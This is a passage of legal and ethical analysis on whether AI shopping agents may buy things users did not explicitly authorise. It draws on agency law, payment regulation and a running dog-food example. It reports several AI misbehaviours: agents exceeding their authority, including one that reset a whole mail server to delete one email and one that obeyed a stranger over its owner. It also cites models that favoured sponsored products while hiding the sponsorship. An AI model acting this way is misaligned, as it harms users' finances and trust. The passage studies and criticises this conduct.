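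The critic Heidi Mertes asks why, if people can make choices about a predictor in advance, we don't simply ask them about treatment. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that health systems have promoted advance directives for decades with limited success, and that existing directives often don't fit the situation patients end up in. They also accept a suggestion that predictors should aim at a patient's deeper values rather than the choice the patient would actually make. For example, if someone would have refused a drip only because of a morbid fear of needles, doctors should not withhold the medicine once that person is unconscious.

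All of these replies depend on the patient being unable to answer. Earp and colleagues intend their predictor for cases in which direct information is missing, and doctors ask adults who are able to decide. Few people would defend a hospital that operated on a conscious patient because a model predicted the patient would agree, however good the model. The replies therefore seldom apply to an AI shopping agent, which can nearly always ask the shopper.

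S's doctors also have to make a decision, because continuing to feed her and stopping both have serious consequences. But if the agent does nothing about the joint supplement, the owner can usually buy it tomorrow. The advice to follow deeper values also works poorly for agents. An agent that cancels an owner's order of cheese treats because the owner deeply wants a healthier dog is acting like the daughter with the salt.

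The medical parallel is strongest when the user can't be reached and waiting could leave them worse off, as when a cheap fare expires while they are asleep on a plane. If the agent does nothing, the user loses the chance to choose, so the agent has a better excuse for acting on its best guess. But it could often have asked before take-off what to do if the fare dropped.

### The case for not asking

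An agent that can ask for permission may still have good reason not to. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2014) points out that many people would rather leave decisions about matters such as health or retirement plans to somebody they trust. He calls it a form of paternalism when an institution makes them choose anyway, because it overrides what they want, supposedly for the sake of their freedom. By the same reasoning, an agent that demands approval for every bag of dog food may be imposing its designer's idea of a careful shopper.

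One alternative is a default, an outcome that applies unless the person changes it. A single default for everyone will suit some people badly, but data about past choices make it possible to personalise defaults. Predictive shopping extends this idea to purchases, with sellers using such data to send people things before they choose them. Sunstein thinks that whether people should choose for themselves depends largely on how the burden of making decisions compares with the harm from errors.

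In the earlier supplement example, an unwanted jar costs $10 to return. Suppose the owner values the attention needed to answer a question at 50 cents. If p is the probability that the owner wants the jar, buying without asking is better than asking when 10(1 − p) is less than 0.50, so p must exceed 95 percent. Without the option of asking, the threshold was 67 percent. If the question interrupts something important and the owner values that attention at $2, the threshold falls to 80 percent. If the attention is worth 50 cents but the owner cannot return the jar and loses $35, the threshold rises to about 98.6 percent.

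This is a good argument for asking less often about cheap, returnable and predictable things. It doesn't establish that the agent has permission, because the calculation leaves out who makes the decision. A designer could add a penalty for resentment to account for people like the colleague with the book. But the father who asks for the salt is complaining because he thinks the decision belongs to him, not because his daughter has underestimated how annoyed he will be.

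Choosing can also have value for the person who does it. Sunstein acknowledges that people learn and develop their own tastes and values by choosing, and a system of predicted purchases could prevent this. A related worry is that people form adaptive preferences by adjusting to the options they have. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, discusses these preferences in connection with consent and the same two concerns about autonomy. If an agent always buys the same few brands, its user may come to want only those, making the agent's predictions more accurate partly through its own influence.

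Sunstein also surveyed people about predictive shopping and found that most preferred to choose for themselves. The results are from 2014, before anyone had used an agent like Muse or Dots, and attitudes may have changed. Still, they make it harder to defend unrequested purchases by appeal to hypothetical consent. If what people would say when asked determines whether a purchase is permitted, the same test applies to the practice of predicting and buying, which most of Sunstein's respondents rejected. The minority who like the idea can sign up for it.

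### Agreeing once to be predicted

A user who signs up and tells an agent "buy whatever you think I'd want" has actually consented to a way of making decisions, and the agent's predictions then determine what it does under that consent. This second-order consent answers Dworkin's objection. It also respects sovereignty, since people can exercise their final say by handing some decisions to someone else.

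The user has to give permission themselves, however. The personalised medical predictor would estimate patients' preferences about both treatment and how others should decide for them. If a shopping agent similarly predicted that the user would probably like automatic buying and switched it on, it would again be relying on hypothetical consent. Predicting that the user would approve of switching it on would also be hypothetical consent. The agent cannot consent on the user's behalf either. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, notes that under European law an AI agent has no will of its own and consent always comes from a person.

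Even when someone has actually consented, there are competing views of what their consent covers. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* gives the example of telling a friend they may stay at your summer house without mentioning their dog. On one view, the permission covers the dog only if you intended it to. On another, you must also have successfully communicated that intention. Dougherty prefers a third view, that the permission covers whatever the evidence sufficiently supports, including evidence your friend had a duty to collect. Past visits and local customs count as evidence, but the friend may also have to ask you. How much evidence is enough depends partly on what happens if the friend is wrong.

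A user who tells an agent to "buy whatever you think I'd want" with groceries and dog food in mind probably never intended to permit a yearly subscription, so the first view excludes it. The second does too, since the user cannot have communicated an intention they didn't have. Dougherty's view is less protective in one respect, because what people say publicly can outweigh what they privately meant, and "whatever" is a broad word. But his view also requires more checking as the stakes rise. The agent might not need to ask before buying a familiar $10 item, but it would need to ask about a subscription, and asking about that particular subscription is a request for fresh consent. Second-order consent therefore works best for small purchases, which people had the least reason to object to anyway.

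It can also fail because the user didn't know what they were agreeing to. Earp and colleagues want explicit consent for each type of data that a medical predictor uses. A shopper who expected an agent to learn from past orders has not obviously agreed to purchases based on private messages about the dog's health. The predictor may also change. If a routine model update alters which products the agent picks, a user who watched the old version for a month and trusted it will now be relying on a version they have never seen work.

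The phrase "what I'd want" could mean what the user would buy if left alone or what the user would be glad to have bought, and the Friday cheese treats fit only the first meaning. Doctors must decide which meaning applies for an unconscious patient, but a provider can ask the user at the start. The user should also be able to change the answer later. If the user asked the agent in January to stop buying treats and asks for a packet in March, Enoch's salt example suggests that the agent should remind them of the earlier request and then, if they insist, buy the treats.

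Woodard's main practical criticism of Dougherty is that the evidence-based view is very hard to apply. It requires people to weigh customs, personal history, the stakes and the effort of finding out more, and the two sides may reasonably disagree about the result. An agent would have to weigh all this for every purchase, and its provider might have to defend the answer to an angry customer. Permission to spend up to $20 a month on returnable pet supplies, with no subscriptions, leaves much less to argue about than "whatever you think I'd want".

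## What does a general instruction allow an agent to do?

People who hire help usually give loose instructions, and when something goes wrong, a court may have to decide what those instructions covered. For human agents, the central concept is actual authority. American judges often take the rules from the American Law Institute's Restatements of Agency (the second dates from 1958, the third from 2006). Rasmusen (1995), in *The Economics of Agency Law and Contract Formation*, cautions that a Restatement does not bind judges, who are supposed to follow their own state's decisions.

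### What an agent may infer

Rasmusen quotes section 33 of the Second Restatement, which gives an agent authority to do whatever it can reasonably infer the principal wants it to do. An agent that works by prediction must still draw that inference in light of the principal's "manifestations", meaning words or conduct that convey something, and of the facts the agent knows or should know at the time. The inference must also be about what the principal wants the agent to do. An owner may want a joint supplement but prefer to choose it in person, so correctly inferring that the owner wants one doesn't establish that the owner wants the agent to choose it.

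The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) keeps both requirements. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority to take an action if it reasonably believes, in accordance with the principal's manifestations to it, that the principal wishes it to do so. Under section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, actual authority covers action "designated or implied" in the principal's manifestations, plus acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Lawyers call the authority to do what the principal spelled out express authority, and the authority to do what naturally goes with it implied authority. For example, someone hired to drive a package across the country has implied authority to buy petrol at the principal's expense, because the package won't arrive without it.

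An agent told to buy something does not have authority to accept every term of the sale. In an example that Open Casebook adapts from the Restatement, Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books. The seller, Paul's enemy from junior high school, offers a contract that sends any claim about the old bullying to private arbitration instead of a court. Adam has authority to buy the books but not to accept that clause. In *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), a court similarly held that a tax and estate planning lawyer had no authority to sign the arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form.

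An agent told to buy something can probably also accept the terms that ordinarily come with it. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which homeowners' roofers ordered, opened and installed shingles that had contract terms printed on the package. The court held the homeowners to those terms. By the same reasoning, an agent that buys dog food can probably accept the shop's ordinary conditions of sale, but it does not need to join a loyalty scheme or agree to marketing emails to get the food.

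Under Section 2.02, if an instruction is unclear but the agent knows what the principal means by it, that meaning governs. Otherwise the agent should interpret the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context.

An agent can therefore be wrong about what the principal wanted and still have authority. A court opinion on Justia, a case law website, quotes a Restatement passage under which an agent who reasonably inferred that the principal intended the act had authority "although that was not the principal's intent". The principal then bears the consequences of an honest misunderstanding, because the principal could have given a clearer instruction.

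An agent that doubts its own authority has a weaker claim to implied authority. The Supreme Court of California held that an employee had no implied authority to promise someone a full commission unless he believed he had that authority. The court cited his request for express authorization on another matter as evidence that he did not. Software may not have beliefs in the relevant sense, but its logs can contain similar evidence. In the shopping tests by Shimizu and colleagues, models often bought products after marking the product information as inadequate. A provider would have trouble defending such a purchase as based on a reasonable inference.

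Agency law thus leaves plenty of room for inference, but the inference has to start from something the principal conveyed to the agent. A search history rarely qualifies. Someone who types "dog limping back leg" into a search engine is looking for information, not telling anyone to buy anything. The searches are context that could help an agent interpret an instruction such as "get something for the dog's leg", but only if the person gave one.

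Conduct can convey assent too, and a provider might point out that the user connected the search history to the agent. But what that connection conveys depends on what the user thought it was for. Turning on a setting labelled "buy things I seem to need" conveys a wish for the agent to buy things, while connecting an email account so that the agent can find receipts does not.

### The early order, the new brand and the joint supplement

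The dog's owner told the agent, "Keep ordering dog food when it runs low, up to $80 a month." This probably gives the agent actual authority to order early when it learns of a coming shortage. The obvious objective is that the dog should always have food, and a reasonable assistant who knew of the shortage would not wait for the bag to run down. The answer could change if the agent knew that the owner had no room for a second bag, or if it bought several months' supply at once and the owner had to find room for it.

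The other brand is harder to judge. If the owner once complained about a substitution, the agent knows that "dog food" means the usual brand. If the owner has never mentioned brands, the answer depends on the circumstances. Buying another brand serves the owner's objective when the usual food is out of stock everywhere and the bag is almost empty. But if the only benefit is saving $4, three years of identical orders are a good reason to keep buying the usual brand or ask. A reasonable person who could resolve their doubts with a text message would usually send one.

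Suppose the dog is allergic to chicken, the owner has told nobody, and the agent replaces an out-of-stock lamb food with a chicken one. The agent probably had authority, because its mistake was reasonable. But if the vet's diagnosis is in an inbox the agent can read, the allergy may be a fact the agent "should know" under section 33. A human assistant who opened the owner's mail every morning could hardly claim to have missed the diagnosis. By the same reasoning, the more personal data a provider collects to improve its predictions, the harder it should be to excuse a purchase the data would have ruled out.

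The agent has no actual authority to buy the joint supplement. The owner did not mention it, and the agent can keep the dog fed without buying it. The $80 ceiling limits what the agent may spend on dog food and does not authorize it to spend the remainder on something else. A more accurate prediction of the owner's preferences would not change this, because the purchase would still not be incidental to any instruction the owner gave.

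A different instruction could authorize the same purchase. If the owner had said, "Look after the dog's joints, up to $80 a month," the searches, the price and the dog's age would help the agent decide what the owner wanted it to do. The supplement might still be a bad idea with a vet's appointment two days away, but it would be within the subject of the instruction.

Under section 8.09, an agent must act only within its actual authority, and an agent who exceeds it may have to compensate the principal. Whether the owner must still pay the merchant depends partly on apparent authority.

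### How authority can end without a revocation

A principal can withdraw actual authority at any time by telling the agent. Under section 3.10, this generally works whatever their contract provides, and it takes effect once the agent has notice. But people may forget to cancel standing orders. For example, an owner whose dog has just died may have other things to think about, and so receive another bag of dog food two weeks later.

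Under Section 3.09, actual authority ends when something happens from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal "no longer would assent" to its acting. In *Kip v. Howes*, an 1869 case on CounselStack, the court based this reasoning on what everyone is presumed to know about human character, namely that people do not want to continue an authority that has become useless to them.

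The law allows a prediction of what the principal would say to end an agent's authority, but not to create it. An agent that reasonably concludes that the owner would no longer want dog food must stop buying it, even if the owner hasn't told it to. But it may not buy a joint supplement just because it reasonably concludes that the owner would like one. This difference makes sense because, as with the vegan user's leather collar, the user can usually correct a mistaken refusal to buy. However, if the agent wrongly concludes that the dog has died, cancelling the order could leave the dog without food, so the agent should ask the owner first.

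The agent also needs some way to learn what has happened. Section 3.09 depends on what the agent should conclude, and an agent that sees only the order history has no evidence that the dog is dead. Similarly, under section 3.07, an individual principal's death ends the agent's actual authority only when the agent has notice of it. A provider that never checks whether its users are still active could therefore keep placing orders for a dead customer and, formally, still have that authority.

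Authority can also lapse with time. In January 1966 Hubert Pons, who was 84 and in hospital, signed a power of attorney naming his niece, who put it away at home. In November, fifteen days before he died, she took copies to two banks and tried to withdraw a total of $12,609.56, but neither bank paid. His executor sued and lost at trial and on appeal. In *Beaucar v. Bristol Federal Savings & Loan Ass'n*, Judge Kosicki (1969) cited section 105 of the Second Restatement, under which authority with no stated end lasts for a reasonable time. The trial court had found nine months too long, but this was only a second reason for the result, because it had also found that Pons was not competent to sign the document.

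Nine months is not a general limit. According to Kosicki, what counts as reasonable depends on the kind of act, the formality of the authorization and how likely the principal's purposes are to change, among other things. The dog food instruction should last longer than the niece's power did. The owner said "keep", the dog still needs food, and the owner sees a bag arrive every month and could object. An instruction to "grab a cheap flight to Lisbon if you see one" is much more likely to become outdated, and the person who gave it gets no monthly reminder of it. If the agent finds a fare nine months later, the holiday may be over or the couple may have separated.

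### When a general instruction is not enough

Lawmakers do not let an agent rely on general words for some acts, however reasonable the inference. A power of attorney often puts an agent in charge of nearly all of a person's finances, sometimes after that person has lost the capacity to supervise. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law for US states, therefore lists acts that the agent may perform only if the document expressly grants the authority. The list in the Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024) includes making gifts, creating or revoking a trust, changing who will receive an asset at the principal's death, and delegating the agent's authority.

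Most of these acts give away property or change who will inherit it. The agent is often a relative who could benefit, and by the time anyone notices, the principal may be unable to say what they wanted.

The rule on gifts addresses inferred preferences. Suppose a grandmother has given each grandchild $200 every Christmas for ten years, and then develops dementia. Her son, who holds a general power of attorney, could predict with great confidence that she would want to give the money again. But the official comment in the Colorado Code (2021) explains that authority to make gifts requires a specific grant, so her past gifts don't authorize him to make more. If she did include a specific grant, her history of making gifts is one of the factors he should consider when using it, along with taxes and her eligibility for benefits.

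The restriction on delegation also matters for AI agents, which can pass parts of a task to other agents. Section 3.15 of the Third Restatement has a similar rule for agency in general, under which an agent may appoint a subagent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so, and remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. An owner who trusts one provider with a payment card has not obviously agreed to let it hand the shopping to a program run by a company the owner has never heard of.

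Stockbroking rules distinguish between choosing what to buy and choosing when to buy it. *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, a rule from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, bars a broker from using discretion in a customer's account unless the customer has first authorized a named individual in writing and the firm has accepted the account in writing. The firm must then approve each discretionary order promptly in writing and review the account often for trades that are too large or too frequent for the customer's resources.

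As an exception, a broker needs no written authorization to choose only the time and price of a trade, as when a customer asks for 100 shares of a particular company and lets the broker decide when to buy. That discretion ends at the close of the business day on which the customer gave it, unless the customer signs and dates a written statement extending it. A separate exception applies to certain institutional orders.

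A similar rule for the dog food order would treat ordering early as a choice of time. The owner would have to put the instruction in writing because it runs for months. The new brand and the joint supplement are choices of product, so the owner would have to authorize discretion over them in writing. A typed message might satisfy such a rule, but "up to $80 a month" would still leave the scope of the discretion unclear.

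The full FINRA system would be absurd for groceries, because a supervisor's time would cost more than the food. Its distinction between timing and selection would be easy to copy, but its requirement to name an individual would be harder. A customer who authorizes a particular broker has some idea of whose judgment they are relying on, whereas the model behind a shopping agent can change with an update.

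FINRA permits one kind of consent by silence. Firms may move customers in bulk from one money market fund to another by sending a letter and treating the lack of a reply as agreement, but only in a few situations, such as a merger of funds. The letter has to compare fees and investment objectives and include a prospectus, and the firm has to wait at least 30 days after mailing it. The procedure covers exchanges of one cash-like investment for another, and a broker could not use it to pick a customer's shares.

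### When merchants pay the provider

A broker who earns a commission on each trade has a reason to trade too much, and a shopping agent's provider has a similar conflict of interest if merchants pay it for sales. Agency law deals with such conflicts through the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the agency relationship (Third Restatement, section 8.01). Other sections forbid an agent to take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's transactions, to deal with the principal on behalf of an adverse party, or to use the principal's confidential information for its own purposes.

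These duties apply to a provider only if it is legally the user's agent, which is still uncertain. If it is, taking a secret commission from a dog food company would plainly breach them. A company that used its agent to sell its own dog food to the owner would also have a conflict, because the seller and the buyer have opposite interests in the price.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and chooses the $450 offer because the provider has a deal with that seller. A spending ceiling can't prevent this, and the user may never learn that anything went wrong, because the item is right and the price is under the limit.

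Loyalty affects what an agent is authorized to do, as well as how it may be compensated, because Section 2.02 makes the agent's fiduciary duty part of the context for interpreting an instruction. An agent therefore may not choose between two plausible meanings of "dog food" by asking which one pays its provider more. If the owner has always bought one brand and the agent switches to another that pays a commission, the provider will find it difficult to argue that the agent was only doing what it thought the owner wanted.

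A commission also makes the agent's choice weaker evidence of what the user wants. Suppose one owner in five wants a joint supplement. Without a commission, the agent buys one for 80 percent of the owners who want it and 10 percent of those who don't. Of 100 owners, 16 get a supplement they want and 8 get one they don't want, so two purchases in three are right. Now suppose a commission makes the agent less cautious, and it buys for 40 percent of the owners who don't want one. There are still 16 wanted purchases, but now 32 unwanted ones, so only one in three is right. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why "our model inferred that you wanted this" is weaker evidence when the provider earns money from the inference.

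There is some evidence that models will favour sponsors. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues cite tests of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues (2026, a different Wu). Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship from users. In experiments by Allouah and colleagues, "Sponsored" labels slightly reduced a product's chance of selection, but those were labels on a merchant's page, not instructions that a provider builds into the agent, which are the greater danger here.

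A provider that takes payments from merchants can still be a loyal agent. Section 8.06 allows a principal to consent to conduct that would otherwise breach the duty, and some users might sensibly accept an agent that is free to use because it is funded by commissions. The agent must obtain the consent in good faith, deal fairly with the principal and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also cover either a specific transaction or a type of transaction that the principal could reasonably expect in the ordinary course. A line in the terms of service such as "we may receive compensation from partners" does little to explain to the owner why a different bag of food has arrived.

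Charging every merchant the same commission would remove the provider's incentive to favor one brand, but not its incentive to have the agent buy something. The provider would earn nothing if the agent decided that the dog did not need a supplement. A fixed monthly fee from the user would avoid that problem, although users would have to be willing to pay it.

### Applying agency law to software

An AI system's objective is also a loose instruction, because programmers can't list every constraint they want the system to respect. Riedl and Desai compare implied authority with value alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human values when their stated objectives are incomplete. In practice, companies train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

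Riedl and Desai illustrate the legal side with an agent told to send a document overnight, for no more than $100, so that it arrives by 10 a.m. The agent can choose between a $95 courier and the $75 postal service, and the courier would probably be a reasonable choice if the post had been unreliable. If the agent spent $150 without authority, it would owe the principal the extra $50. They also mention a real shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. An instruction to buy eggs would normally imply a reasonable effort to keep the cost down, but it can be hard for an agent to judge what is reasonable when bird flu has pushed up every price.

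The comparison works for filling gaps in a task the user has set, but it is less useful for deciding whether the user has set a task at all. A model trained to be helpful has a reason to buy the joint supplement if it expects the owner to be pleased, and the purchase is neither dishonest nor obviously harmful. A human agent with the same good intentions would still lack the authority to make it. Riedl and Desai argue that alignment should also include being loyal to the user and telling third parties whom the agent represents. But even a perfectly loyal agent could overstep by buying something for the user's benefit without permission.

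In a later article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) advise against applying agency law directly to software. They use it to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for technical ways to do both. Penalties influence human agents because people fear them, whereas engineers can prevent software from taking an action at all. Much online commerce runs through application programming interfaces (APIs), which define the requests one program may send to another. If a payment service rejects any order above $80, the agent can't exceed that limit, however it interprets its instructions.

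An API can stop an AI agent from exceeding a limit, which is an advantage over human agents, who can promise to respect a limit and then ignore it. But an API can enforce only rules written in a form a computer can check. It can reject an $81 order that exceeds the spending limit, or an order from an unapproved seller, but it can't check whether the owner meant to allow another brand. A merchant's API also offers limited protection because the merchant wants to sell the supplement. Desai and Riedl suggest that agents should explain themselves before they act as well as afterwards, so that users can prevent mistakes. This helps only if the user has time to read the explanation and object.

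In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) is less optimistic about existing tools. Kolt's main example is an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The goal is very clear, but the user has said little about how the agent may pursue it, including whether it may use any platform, how often it should report back or seek consent, and whether it may delegate work to other agents. These are traditional questions of agency law, which Kolt agrees is useful for identifying them.

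Kolt doubts that the usual ways of making agents comply, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well for AI agents. Each may work poorly when an agent makes decisions that people can't interpret, at great speed and on a large scale. An owner can check twenty purchases a month on a bank statement, but not the thousands of comparisons behind them. A lawsuit over a $35 supplement is rarely worth the trouble. If a million users each lost $35 to the same bad inference, they would lose $35 million in total, but each might have too little at stake to investigate. Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activity more visible and assign liability for harm.

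Desai and Riedl think that existing law and engineering can handle the problem if alignment keeps improving. They disagree with Kolt partly because they have different kinds of acts in mind. Technical controls work well for exact limits, and the models Shimizu and colleagues tested almost never broke a stated price limit. Open-ended goals like those Kolt discusses, and purchases based on inferred preferences, leave far more to the agent's judgment. In those cases, somebody still needs to look at what the agent did and why.

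Cheong and colleagues go further and argue that AI agents are not ready to be legal agents. They give three reasons. First, agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas a model's trainer, its host, the application developer and the user all influence what an AI agent does. Second, AI agents can't reliably fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. They describe tests by Shapira and colleagues (2026) in which one agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email, and another obeyed a stranger's request even though it had recognized that it should consult its owner first. Third, liability cannot deter software, which has no money, reputation or freedom to lose.

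The evidence of unreliability is a good reason to limit what AI agents may do, though some of it comes from models that are now two or three years old. Unreliability does not by itself show that an AI system cannot be an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement imposes duties on people because they are agents, and they don't have to perform those duties well to count as agents. An estate agent who secretly takes money from the other side is still the client's agent, which is why the client can sue for disloyalty.

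Current law excludes every computer program from being a legal agent, as Kleinberger (2011) noted in a textbook written long before today's AI agents, so even a program that never made a mistake would not qualify. The practical question is whether the provider, a company with money and a reputation to lose, should answer to the user as an agent.

The long chain of companies makes that question harder but may not defeat the user's claim. The law already has rules for subagents, and Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that it treats each link in a human chain as a separate principal-agent relationship. A user could hold the provider responsible and leave it to recover its losses from the company that trained the model. Cheong and colleagues object that the provider may not have controlled the decision that caused the harm, and that outsiders will struggle to prove which company made it. They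 suggest shifting the burden of proof to defendants who hold the evidence, or imposing strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for certain kinds of harm.

Cheong and colleagues' most useful observation is that, for software, a standard for judging conduct afterwards becomes a design specification that somebody has to write in advance. A human assistant who is unsure whether to buy the joint supplement has personal reasons to ask, such as keeping the job and avoiding an argument about $35. Software will ask only if its training or instructions lead it to. The dog food agent's provider therefore has to decide, before any owner searches about limping, whether such a search can lead to a purchase.

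## When is the user bound by a purchase the agent was not allowed to make?

The owner in the dog food example never authorized the $35 joint supplement, but the shop that sold it couldn't have known that. It received an order from the owner's account, with a valid card and the usual address, and sent the jar. If sales were always cancelled when the agent lacked permission, shops would have to investigate what each customer had privately allowed their agent to buy before sending anything. Agency law therefore makes principals pay for some purchases that their agents had no right to make, and leaves them to recover the money from the agent.

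### What the shop may believe

Under section 2.03 of the Third Restatement, an agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations". An agent can't create apparent authority on its own. If a program sends a pet shop a message saying that its user has approved an order, the shop has heard nothing from the user and can't rely on the message alone.

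Users usually make these manifestations through conduct. When an agent logs in to a pet shop with the owner's password and pays with the owner's card, the shop can infer that the owner gave the agent both. Past orders strengthen the inference. If the agent has ordered every month for three years and the owner has always paid without complaint, the shop has good reason to think the owner approves of the next order too.

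The belief still has to be reasonable for the particular purchase. A $35 jar next to a bag of dog food looks like ordinary shopping. Forty jars, or a $4,000 underwater treadmill for dogs, should make the shop stop and ask. But the owner's $80 ceiling and the words "dog food" don't limit apparent authority, because the shop never saw them. (A shop that received a signed record of the instruction would have a weaker case.)

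Apparent authority is hard to apply when a shopping agent orders through the user's own account, as many do, because the shop thinks the user is ordering in person and has no belief about an agent. The closest human case is an agent who conceals that they are buying for somebody else. Under section 2.06 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the hidden principal can't rely on private instructions that gave the agent less authority than the shop would reasonably have assumed if it had known about the principal. A court might well treat a hidden shopping agent the same way.

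A court could also decide that the program is not an agent but only the user's instrument, which would make the order the user's own act. Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person", and the official comment includes what the person's electronic agent does. The user would then owe the price whatever the shop believed. To escape an order for forty jars, the user would have to rely on the law of mistake, which can release a party when the other side had reason to know of the error. The law firm note *The Next AI Frontier* (Davis Wright Tremaine, October 2025) reported that courts had yet to apply agency principles to autonomous AI systems. Under either approach, the user would probably have to pay the shop for one ordinary-looking jar.

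Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Suppose the owner switches the agent off on Monday, but an order it had already queued reaches the shop on Wednesday. Under section 3.11, the shop can hold the owner to that order as long as it is still reasonable for the shop to believe that the agent has authority. So an owner who wants to be safe should switch off the agent and also either tell the shop or change the password and the card.

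### Errors and surprises

Section 10 of UETA covers errors that individuals make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. It helps them only if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. When they learn of the error, they must also notify the other side promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them.

Suppose the owner means to ask the shopping agent for 2 bags but types "20 bags". If the provider runs the agent, the owner has arguably made an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent. That might help the owner against the provider, but the shop received a clear order for 20 bags from a program that did what the owner typed. If the agent asked the owner to confirm the 20 bags before ordering, the owner had a chance to correct the error and can no longer rely on it.

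Section 10 doesn't cover the joint supplement, where nobody mistyped anything, and leaves such cases to other law, including the law of mistake.

The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), addresses unexpected actions by automated systems more directly. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it for that purpose. But the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. An owner who asked only for dog food might satisfy the first condition, but the second would fail because the shop saw a normal order. The result could change if the shop's sales program had read the instruction "dog food only" and still got the agent to buy the supplement. The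 model law has no force until a country enacts it.

### Keeping the jar

Even if the owner owed nothing when the jar arrived, their later actions may make them liable for the price. Section 4.01 calls this ratification, which means affirming an earlier act so that it takes effect as if the agent had had actual authority. The owner can ratify the purchase by sending a message saying "Fine, I'll keep it" or through conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption of consent, such as giving the dog a scoop every morning for a month.

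The case is harder if the jar sits unopened in a cupboard. An owner who knows the agent bought it without permission, could easily return it, and lets the return period pass seems to have accepted the purchase. But under section 4.06, a ratification generally doesn't bind someone who didn't know the material facts. An owner who assumes that their partner ordered the jar, or that it came free with the food, hasn't approved the agent's purchase.

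This matters more for the subscription than for the supplement. The owner may feed the dog from the first bag without knowing that the agent agreed to recurring charges. Section 4.07 doesn't allow a principal to ratify only the attractive part of a transaction, so a merchant might argue that the owner also approved the renewals by keeping the bag. That argument should fail because the owner didn't know about the renewals.

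Ratification usually also frees the agent from liability to the principal, because the principal has approved what it did. Section 4.02 makes an exception when the principal ratifies to avoid a loss. An owner who keeps the jar because returning it would cost $10 may therefore have to pay the shop but still have a claim against the provider, if the provider is legally an agent. So a provider can't treat every unreturned item as proof that it acted properly.

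### Disputing a credit card charge

An owner who wants the money back will probably call the card issuer. Under the US Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, which implements it, use of a credit card is unauthorized only if the person who made it had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit from it. The cardholder's liability for unauthorized use is at most $50, and the issuer has to prove that a use was authorized. The card networks promise zero liability, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, but only for unauthorized transactions. Apparent authority, a doctrine that protects merchants, therefore also affects whether cardholders can get their money back from the issuer.

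In the leading case, *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company that leased a Gulfstream jet let its pilot use a fuel card for flights carrying the company's own executives. The pilot also used it for charter flights, for which somebody else was supposed to buy the fuel, and ran up about $89,000 in charges. The Second Circuit appeals court held that the pilot had apparent authority because the fuel sellers had seen the plane's pilot present a card inscribed with the plane's registration number, and pilots customarily carried such cards. Only the identity of the passengers distinguished the permitted purchases from the forbidden ones, and the sellers could not tell from that whether the pilot had authority.

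A shopping agent is in much the same position as the pilot. It orders the permitted dog food and the forbidden supplement through the same account, with the same card, for delivery to the same address. The court distinguished cases like the pilot's from theft, loss and fraud, in which the cardholder hasn't chosen to let anyone use the card.

Towers also said it had told the issuer that the pilot lacked permission, but the court held that this could not end the pilot's apparent authority with the fuel sellers. The current official commentary to Regulation Z is more favorable to cardholders. A cardholder who lets another person use a card is liable when that person exceeds the permission, but only until the cardholder notifies the issuer that the person may no longer use it. Under either rule, notice given after the jar arrives doesn't cancel the charge for it.

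In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), the same court considered a cardholder who had not permitted the use at all. An assistant at a New York real estate firm secretly obtained a card on the firm's account, later applied for another, and charged more than $300,000. American Express sent the firm monthly statements listing the charges, but the assistant's job included screening the mail and reviewing them, and the firm kept paying.

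The court treated the way she had obtained the card as something like theft, so she had no apparent authority at first. But it held that the firm was negligent in not examining statements that would have revealed the fraud, and that this negligence gave her apparent authority for later charges. The firm was protected only until it had a reasonable opportunity to read the first statement showing the fraud.

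The firm's mistake was to let the same person spend the money and check the spending. A user who asks an AI agent to shop, sort the email and pay the card bill has made a similar arrangement. Under *Minskoff*, the bank could have to cover the cost of the first unwanted jar, but the user could have to cover the sixth.

The D.C. Circuit did not go as far in *DBI Architects v. American Express* (2004). It held that failing to inspect statements did not create apparent authority, but that repeatedly paying the charges after receiving the statements did. This distinction does little to protect people whose bills are paid automatically, because the payments continue whether or not anyone reads the statement.

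### Debit cards and bank transfers

For debit cards and electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E apply instead. Under these rules, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit, so apparent authority doesn't matter. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave a card, code or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. The official commentary applies this exclusion even when the person exceeds the consumer's permission. If a dog owner gives a nephew a debit card to buy dog food and the nephew buys a television, the owner is liable for the television.

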